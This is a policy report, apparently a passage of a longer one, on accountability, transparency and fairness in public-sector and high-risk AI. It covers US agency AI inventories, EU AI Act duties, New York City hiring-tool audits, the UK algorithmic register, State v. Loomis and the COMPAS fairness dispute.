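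Agencies do not always give a reason for a downgrade. In July, CBP removed the high-impact label from an identity tool for travellers and deleted its earlier information about safeguards. The inventory contained no justification, although the memorandum requires agencies to publish one. Homeland Security did explain its downgrade of a visa database with facial recognition, describing the database as an advanced search function. It also moved one Transportation Security Administration screening tool up a tier, but marked the tool's appeal process as not applicable, even though Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that its use could lead to someone being detained or prevented from travelling.

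### Pilots, retirements and waivers

ICE took a different approach with a tool that captures and analyses licence plates. Homeland Security had reported that the tool became operational in September 2025, but the July inventory listed it as a pilot. ICE gave no reason for the change and deleted its answers about safeguards, which had all read "in-progress". Drivers can hardly opt out of having their plates captured, so the case for a pilot exemption would depend mainly on whether ICE had limited the tool's scale and duration.

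Other agencies said they had stopped using systems that did not meet the tier's requirements. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every such use, and NASA said it had removed them. ICE retired its Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate people in immigration proceedings from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The score closely resembled a pretrial risk score, and ICE had classed it as high-impact. Its retirement is weak evidence that the tier works, because the score may simply not have helped ICE as intended, as Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed.

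Agencies had made little use of waivers by April. The Energy Department had one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the tool did not need a waiver because the department did not class it as high-impact.

Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer much broader power. Its new AI policy took effect in September 2026 and lets the officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Bowman called it a rule with "its own off switch", objecting that the officer can grant waivers without independent review, public notice or an end date.

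The policy requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the chief AI officer should still have to follow OMB's conditions when waiving one of OMB's safeguards. The new power matters more for Homeland Security's own bans, such as the one on using AI for improper large-scale tracking of people. In September ICE signed a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people and flag possible crimes in advance. ICE said it would assess whether any AI used under the contract complied with the policy, but the chief AI officer could now waive the relevant ban.

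### What a completed inventory can show

Even complete answers show little about how well a system works. Of the nine fields for deployed high-impact uses, seven are multiple-choice questions, such as whether the agency has tested the system and whether it has an appeal process. The other two cover the system's potential impacts and how the agency consulted people. None of the nine is for test results. An agency can therefore report that it tested a colonoscopy tool without saying how many abnormalities the tool missed, or whether it missed more of them in one group of patients.

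Anex-Ries warned against treating the inventory as "a box-checking exercise". Friedler noted that Veterans Affairs had published more detail about its risk management in 2024 than in the 2025 release. The department may still be doing the same work, but outsiders now have less evidence of it. Agencies' public statements can also be more positive than their inventory entries. NASA said that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, while its inventory showed that monitoring was unfinished and that nobody had completed an independent review.

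Agencies leave some AI systems out of their inventories entirely. In 2023, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of 20 agencies. It later found that the IRS's inventory omitted several AI tools that officials said were contracted to help build criminal cases. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by the April deadline, but in May GAO reported that the agency had not consistently disclosed its AI uses. Its inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses in September, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). If an inventory lists a system but leaves a field blank, the public can still ask about the missing information, whereas a defendant whose case began with an unlisted tool may never learn that AI was involved.

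## Accountability: duties, human oversight and remedies

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system is responsible for how it builds the system, and the deployer is responsible for how it uses it. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, can investigate both. These duties have not yet taken effect, so there are no results to judge yet. But researchers have tested human oversight in experiments, and New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023.

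### The chain of duties in the EU AI Act

| Step | Who acts | Record | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management and conformity assessment | Provider | Technical documents and a declaration of conformity | The provider itself, for most uses in Annex III |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | A completed questionnaire | The authority receives it but does not have to approve it |
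| Human oversight | Staff chosen by the deployer | System logs | Mainly the deployer |
| Incident reporting | Deployer and provider | An incident report | The authority |
| Complaint | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | The complaint | The authority |

The provider must identify and reduce the system's foreseeable risks, including after the system is in use, and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. According to *Obligations of providers and deployers*, Eduverse's unofficial copy of the amended Act, the provider must also sign a declaration that the system meets the requirements, add the CE mark, and enter the system in an EU database where the Act requires it. If the system later turns out to break the rules, the provider must correct it.

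Under the European Commission's *Article 43* text, providers carry out the conformity assessment of their own systems in seven of the eight areas of Annex III. Only biometric systems may need an assessment by an outside body. A company that sells a pretrial risk score can therefore certify its own product.

The deployer's first major duty is the fundamental rights impact assessment, set out in the European Commission's *Article 27* text. A court or public hospital must complete one before it first uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III. So must private companies that provide public services, and those that use AI to score people's credit or price their life or health insurance. The assessment describes how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it could affect, and the specific risks to those people. It also covers human oversight and what the deployer will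 do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

The duty in Article 27 to assess a system's effect on people's rights has several gaps. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so a hospital could introduce AI that reads scans without this assessment. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. A court that did this could miss a local problem, such as police records that list arrests but not acquittals. The deployer must send its results to the authority, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for approval or to consult the people affected.

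The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to monitor the running system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. That is short for criminal justice, where a case can easily last longer, but the deployer must also keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose. If the deployer has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authority. It must also report serious incidents to the provider immediately, and then to the authority. Police forces can leave sensitive operational data out of these reports.

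Incident reporting works best for failures that people can see. When a drug pump injures a patient by giving the wrong dose, staff can see the injury and its likely cause. If the hospital score ranks a sick patient too low for the nurse programme, the patient gets ordinary care and staff may see nothing to report.

### Penalties

A provider or deployer that breaches its main duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7%, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. However, *Article 99*, a copy of the Act's original text, lists breaches of the deployer's duties under Article 26 but not failure to carry out the impact assessment under Article 27. A fine for skipping the assessment may therefore depend on national law. Member states also decide how far to fine their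 own public authorities, so the largest penalties may not apply to a court or a public hospital.

### Whether human oversight works

Human oversight is meant to catch errors that remain after the provider's work. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output, override it and stop the system safely. Overseers should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

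The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can drop this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration or border control, the fields in which a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address a requirement that human oversight be effective. For example, an inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button, but not that a tired official would press it when needed.

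Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which had three stages.

First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants for jobs and loans. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to give back. The researchers used the results to measure how well each person would perform as an employee or borrower.

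The researchers then trained AI models to predict that performance. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which cut accuracy in the hiring task from about 91% to 85%.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to use a fair AI and 477 to use a generic one. They told each AI group which kind of AI it had, and warned the generic AI group that relying on it could lead to discrimination. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose performed well.

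They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women over men. With the fair AI this bias disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a bias against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when its grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. But they overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, and the overrides did not cancel out its discrimination. This is a problem for the Act's approach to automation bias, because the participants had received a plain warning and followed the generic AI anyway.

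The experiment is a limited guide to courts and hospitals. The stakes were a few euros, the "applicants" were strangers on a screen, and the professionals could not interview anyone. Most of them would also have earned more by always following the AI, whether it was fair or not, so correcting discrimination could cost them money. That incentive may be realistic, since participants said in follow-up interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

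The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Joint Research Centre, concluded from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. In 2021, Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that required human oversight and argued that people generally cannot do what these policies require. Green argued that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can answer any criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say, and that they let vendors and agencies shift blame to that person. Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify doing so and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and then get public approval.

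### Training, time and authority

Defenders of human oversight reply that these failures come from doing it badly. An official who has ten minutes for each case, knows where the system tends to go wrong and will not be punished for disagreeing with it should do better than one without these advantages. *Better together*, a legal article on the AI Act, argues that oversight can promote fairness by addressing bias in AI, and discusses empathy as another part of fairness. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record every override and look for patterns, which would help them find faults in the system and its overseers.

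The interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues give this reply some support. Participants said they had little experience with AI, wanted clearer guidance on when to override it, and rarely found out whether a decision had been right. The researchers recommend training and clear rules on overriding, but their experiment tested neither, so it does not show how much either would help. Feedback may be the hardest to provide, because a judge who jails a defendant never learns whether that person would have come back to court.

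The reply also depends on money. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the Agriculture Department, called having a human in the loop "untenable". Will reports that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work with minimal privileges and then report back to staff. Rojas was discussing IT and network tools, where continuous monitoring might replace some human review. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection said at the same event that humans should stay in the loop. Applying Rojas's argument to decisions about benefits or bail would be a much bigger step. Still, an agency that lacks the staff to supervise its own networks may also struggle to give caseworkers time to question a score.

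Until July 2026, the EU's AI Act required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The EU decided that this was too burdensome, especially for small firms, and now requires only measures to help staff learn about AI. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to train the people who oversee those systems.

### Compulsory audits in New York City

An outside audit can check an AI system without relying on one official to stay alert. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. It covers software that employers use to select people for jobs or promotion. Each year, the employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias, and must post a summary online. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool.

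The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply fully with this audit law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

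*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found that, of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. For the study, 155 students searched for these documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market could differ. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

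These figures cannot show that about 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under city rules, this happens when an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software on similar applicants, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

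Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has posted no audit and outsiders cannot tell whether it has no such tool, has decided that the law does not cover its tool, or is hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The US federal government's "principal basis" test has a similar weakness, but public inventories let outsiders see some of what the agencies excluded.

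The published results may look better than the market as a whole. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then did not post it. An employer's lawyers might reasonably prefer not to post a poor result, because the city's fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

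The audits were often incomplete. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits, which covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many applicants had not given their race or sex, and the researchers show that tools that seemed to pass the four-fifths rule could often fail it once these applicants were included. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, erasing the earlier record. The researchers recommend a central archive and a standard format for audits.

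The city did little to find violations. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

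The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. But Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the city declined to look for violations beyond those people complain about, or to study why it received so few complaints. Their firm sells hiring audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. The city cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because a department that waits for complaints on a faulty hotline would find little either way.

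More inspectors would help, but they would still have to work out which employers the law covers. A simple remedy would be to make every large employer declare which hiring tools it uses and justify any exemption it claims. The EU AI Act's documentation rule for exempted systems does only part of this.

### What an appeal must include

Audits and fines may improve a system for future users, but they do not release a defendant who is already in jail. If a pretrial risk score is too high because the court's data include another person's conviction, the defendant needs to know that the court used a score and see what went into it to correct the error. Deployers of systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act must tell people when the system makes or assists with a decision about them, although separate data protection rules govern notice in law enforcement.

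Knowing about the mistake helps only if someone can fix it. The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and should look at the underlying evidence, not just run the same score again. The review also has to happen quickly, because a defendant who wins after three weeks in jail may already have lost a job. Finally, someone has to check whether the same fault affected other people, and correct the original record so that the false conviction doesn't raise the score again after the next arrest.

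Under the AI Act, anyone may complain to the market surveillance authority, which can use the complaint in supervising the product, but the complaint does not overturn a court's bail ruling or compensate the defendant. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, describes the rights under the Act as limited compared with those under the GDPR. The Act leaves other legal remedies in place, as the European Commission's *Recital 170* explains, so the defendant would still need to appeal against the bail ruling in the ordinary way. In New York, a job seeker who objects to a hiring tool has no right under Local Law 144 to have a person assess the application instead. US federal agencies are supposed to offer appeals where appropriate, but they have reported few appeal processes so far.

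Even a good appeal process mainly corrects errors of fact. A defendant can prove that a conviction on their record belongs to someone else, but cannot prove in advance that they will return to court. Patients whom the hospital score ranks too low may never learn that the nurse programme exists, so they have no reason to appeal. To find them, the hospital would have to check how sick the patients it left out were, and whether some groups were sicker than others.

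## Transparency: what is disclosed and to whom

The EU AI Act sets separate disclosure rules for four audiences.

| Audience | What they need to know | What the Act provides for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | What the system is for, how accurate it is and where it fails | Instructions for use |
| Regulator | Whether the provider's claims are true, and what went wrong after a failure | A technical file and automatic logs |
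| Public | Which systems are in use, and who uses them | A database |
| Affected person | That AI played a part, and why the decision went as it did | Notice and, for some decisions, an explanation |

The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. The technical file gives more detail on the design, training data and tests. Outsiders do not see this file, so they depend on a regulator to read it and act on any problem it reveals.

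### The EU database

The EU database will cover the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires providers to register these systems, including any they have exempted from the high-risk tier, and requires public bodies to register their use of high-risk ones. Private deployers do not have to register, so the database would omit a private hospital's use of a patient score. It would also omit AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the public part of the database to be easy to navigate and machine-readable.

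Systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control are registered in a section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and their entries are shorter than those for other systems. Statewatch's *Annex II*, the civil liberties group's copy of the original list of fields, marks the ones that do not apply to police and border systems. These include the description of the system's data and logic, and the summary of the deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment.

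Police have good reasons to hide some details. A money launderer who knew which transactions trigger an alert could avoid them, for example. But the exemption covers the whole field of law enforcement, even where disclosure would do no harm. A defendant who learns that a risk score counts an old conviction can't change that conviction. A pretrial risk score would probably be hidden if it fell under the Act's entry for law enforcement, and public if it fell under the entry for systems that assist judges.

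### The UK's register

The UK already has a public register of algorithmic tools used in government. The government launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021 as a voluntary template for describing these tools, and in February 2024 made it mandatory for central government departments and some other public bodies. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) explains that the duty covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public directly. Each record has a short plain summary and a longer section on the tool's data, risks and human oversight.

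The UK register had fewer than ten records in 2022 (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*). By mid-2026 it had 133, while the Dutch register had 1,507, as Das and Guha (2026) found in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, the UK government says that by the end of 2025 it had published records for every tool its departments had identified as in scope by March 2025. But nobody outside the departments checks whether they identified every tool in scope.

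Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from 17 registers and similar sources. They found that almost every field in the UK records was filled in, but a completed field can still contain little information. They also report that only the US register covers appeals, which seems to be a mistake because at least one UK record has a field called "Appeals and review".

That record, published by Hampshire and Thames Valley Police in 2022, describes a tool then in development for predicting further harm after a report of domestic abuse. It shows both the value and the limits of the register. The police disclosed that their existing questionnaire put only about 47% of cases in the right risk category, and that an early version of the new tool did about 20 percentage points better. They also listed dozens of risks, including biased predictions and officers relying on the tool when they should use their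 own discretion. However, they had not yet designed an appeals process, and they promised impact assessments before the tool went into use.

By 2025 the police had still not added the assessments or updated the record, so readers could learn only from other sources that the project was on hold. Pi and colleagues, who examined the record, point out that organisations write their own entries, no regulator reviews them, and organisations face no penalty for leaving a tool out.

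The other police record concerns West Midlands Police's exploratory analysis of sexual convictions. DSIT, the department that runs the standard, confirmed in its *Response* to a freedom of information request that these were the only two police submissions. In June 2026 the list of organisations on the register's website, *Algorithmic transparency records*, still had only two police entries, although England and Wales have 43 territorial forces. The list also included NHS England and the health department but no hospital trusts, so patients can't use it to find out which tools a local hospital has bought.

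Police forces are now expected to complete ATRS records under professional guidance, but the law does not require them to. In January 2026 a government minister, Lord Katz, opposed an amendment that would have made the records compulsory. He argued that the standard was too technical to inform the public and that compulsory disclosure could reveal police tactics (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The first objection is weak, because the template already includes a plain summary, which the government could improve. The second is stronger for covert surveillance than for a tool that grades domestic abuse cases. Administrative burden may also be a factor, since it worried some officers interviewed for *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency* (Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, 2023).

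China has nearly the opposite arrangement. Companies must register public-facing AI services with the regulator before launch and submit detailed security assessments, but Pi and colleagues found that the public gets only brief summaries in downloadable Word files. The regulator can block a service that fails its review, whereas journalists and campaigners in the UK can read far more about a tool but cannot stop its use.

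### The right to an explanation

A register can show that a court uses a risk score, but not why a defendant's score was high. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The explanation covers the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

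The right to an explanation does not cover systems that are high-risk only as medical devices, so a patient could not use it to ask why software did not flag a shadow on a scan. EU or national law can restrict the right, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The deployer has to explain a system that another company built, and may know little about how it works. Few people are likely to use the right before December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply to these uses.

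Data protection law is clearer about what a useful explanation contains. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to know which personal data the company had used and how, in terms an ordinary person could understand. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much the customer could see.

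### *State v. Loomis*

An American court dealt with trade secrecy very differently. In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge cited the risk assessment as one reason for ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

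Loomis could see the scores and the answers behind them, but not how COMPAS weighted the answers or converted them into scores. Its developer, then called Northpointe, treated that method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that the secrecy violated his constitutional right to due process because nobody could check whether the scores were accurate. He also objected that the scores described groups, not individuals, and took gender into account.

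The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments in July 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The ruling did restrict how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also explain what else supports the sentence. Any sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

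- the company has kept the weights and method secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether they disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) objected that these warnings do not help a judge assess a score. A judge who learns that nobody has tested COMPAS in Wisconsin still doesn't know whether the score is too high, too low or about right. It would be more useful to know how many local people with the same score had reoffended, and how often the tool had been wrong for different groups. The warnings might still make some judges more cautious, but a warning did not stop the professionals in the European Commission's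 experiment from following a discriminatory AI.

In a separate opinion in State v. Loomis, Justice Shirley Abrahamson of the Wisconsin Supreme Court wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. The court had refused to let Northpointe, the tool's developer, file a brief that might have explained it.

### Secret and published scores

Checking the inputs to a risk score is of limited use without knowing how much each one affects the score. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with an almost perfect record of rehabilitation, was denied parole in 2016 after receiving a high COMPAS score. He found a mistake in one of the answers but, without knowing the weights, could not show how much it had affected the score or persuade anyone to correct it. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who described the case in the *New York Times* in 2017, noted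 that he eventually won parole but might have gone home much earlier.

The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score used in many US courts, has published weights. Its measure of the risk of missing court adds:

- 1 point for another charge pending at the time of the alleged offence;
- 1 point for a previous conviction;
- 2 points for one missed court date in the past two years, or 4 for more than one;
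- 1 point for an older missed date.

A published table converts the total into a score from 1 to 6. Suppose a defendant has a previous conviction and one recent missed court date, which total 3 points and give a score of 4. If the missed date came from someone else's record, the correct total is 1 point and the score is 2. A defence lawyer could work out the correct score by hand before the bail hearing.

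Companies argue that secrecy protects their investment and encourages them to develop better tools. This argument would be stronger if the secret tools were much more accurate than simple models. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a model using only age and the number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Courts can also protect a company's code without hiding it from the defence. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered that a defendant's experts be given access to the source code of a DNA analysis program, under a protective order limiting what they could do with it.

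A score can be unfair even when its weights are public. If police arrest people more readily in one neighbourhood, its residents will collect more points. But publishing the weights lets researchers find out which factors cause the difference and test what would happen without them.

### What makers of medical AI disclose

Hospitals often have little public information about the AI devices they buy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for each device it authorises. In 2025 researchers scored 1,012 summaries of AI devices authorised up to December 2024 on whether they included 17 characteristics of the model and its performance. The average score was 3.3 out of 17, and it rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA issued voluntary principles for good practice in 2021. Nearly half of the summaries included no clinical study, and more than half included no performance measure,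 such as the share of disease cases the device detects. Few described the training data.

Information about who took part in the tests is especially scarce. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023, and found demographic information for 4.5% of them and an assessment of bias for 8.7%. Reporting may be improving. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had summaries that gave race or ethnicity. Even so, a hospital that serves mostly Black patients usually could not tell from the summary whether anyone had tested the device on Black patients.

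These figures measure what is public, not what companies tested. The FDA receives much more in confidence, and US rules on health record software have tried to give clinicians more information about some prediction tools. A hospital can also ask for test results before it signs a contract. Public summaries matter because a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get those results or the staff to interpret them.

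### When disclosure leads to correction

Publication alone may change nothing. Employers in New York City can post a poor audit result and keep using the same hiring tool, and Hampshire and Thames Valley Police faced no penalty for leaving their record out of date. Readers also need to be able to find the information. Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but many are hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

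Disclosure has worked better when it reached people who could force a change. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many people's budgets fell sharply. The state called the formula a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of those affected, obtained the formula through the court, and learned that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records before building it because so many contained errors. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated due process, and ordered the state to fix it.

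Public comparison can also put pressure on companies that want to protect their reputation. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that classified people's gender from photographs, and found that it made the most errors on darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had cut their error rates for this group by 17 to 31 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not included, had error rates of about 31% and 23% for the same group. The companies may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that naming the first three and publishing comparable figures helped.

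A vendor of pretrial risk scores faces less of this pressure because its customers are courts, and the defendants harmed by errors cannot choose another product. Their lawyers could challenge the errors, but they would need the inputs, the weights and often an expert before the bail hearing, which may be only a day or two after the arrest.

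## Fairness: measuring and correcting unequal error

People can disagree about whether a risk score is fair even when a court has published every weight in it. Both sides may have correct figures, because fairness can be measured in several ways and a score that does well on one measure may have to do badly on another. The figures can also be misleading if the records of arrests or medical spending behind them are a poor guide to crime or illness.

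### The main measures

Suppose a court flags every defendant whose score is above a cutoff, and later checks whom the police arrested again. Let S be the score, c the cutoff, and Y the outcome, which is 1 for people whom the police arrest again and 0 for everyone else. P(A | B) means the share of the people in B for whom A is true. For any group of defendants:

- the base rate is p = P(Y = 1), the share of the group who have the outcome;
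- the true positive rate is TPR = P(S > c | Y = 1), the share of people with the outcome whom the score correctly flags;
- the false positive rate is FPR = P(S > c | Y = 0), the share of people without the outcome whom the score wrongly flags;
- the positive predictive value is PPV = P(Y = 1 | S > c), the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

The FPR matters most to defendants who would have stayed out of trouble, because it is their chance of a wrong flag. A judge who sees a flag may care more about the PPV, which is the chance that the flag is right.

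Predictive parity means that the PPV is the same in every group. Calibration makes a similar comparison at each score s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group B)

If a score is calibrated and 40% of Black defendants who scored 6 are later arrested, about 40% of white defendants who scored 6 will be too. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because one group may have more people far above the cutoff.

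### How the measures are linked

In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the score correctly flags TPR × pN of them. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of people without the outcome, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

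The group's size cancels out of the formula, but its base rate remains. The table applies the formula to two invented groups with the same PPV and TPR.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With the outcome (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Correctly flagged (TPR 70%) | 350 | 210 |
| All flagged (PPV 60%) | 583 | 350 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| Without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
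| False positive rate | 46.7% | 20% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups (equal PPV), and the score flags the same share of people who have the outcome in each. Yet people without the outcome are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to group A. That group has more correct flags, so with equal PPV it must also have more wrong ones. It also has fewer people without the outcome, so each of them is more likely to be wrongly flagged. This can happen even if the score does not use group membership.

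### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the risk score in Eric Loomis's case, was biased against Black defendants. Its journalists obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a medium or high score (5 or more out of 10) as a flag, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court.

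| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Correctly flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Wrongly flagged | 805 | 349 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of rearrested people not flagged | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were more likely to have received a low score.

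These figures contain an error. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had kept some rearrested people it could not have followed for two years, while correctly dropping similar people who had not been rearrested. This inflated the overall rearrest rate from about 36% to 45% but had little effect on the false positive rates.

In *Response to ProPublica*, COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, published its own analysis of the data and rejected the conclusion of racial bias. The company argued that the right test was predictive parity, which COMPAS roughly met.

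Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, one of whom was from the federal courts' administrative office, preferred calibration as a measure of fairness. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, they found similar rearrest rates for white and Black defendants in each risk category: 29% and 35% for low scores, 53% and 56% for medium, and 73% and 75% for high. They worried that the accusation of bias would discourage courts from using tools that might be less biased than unaided judgement.

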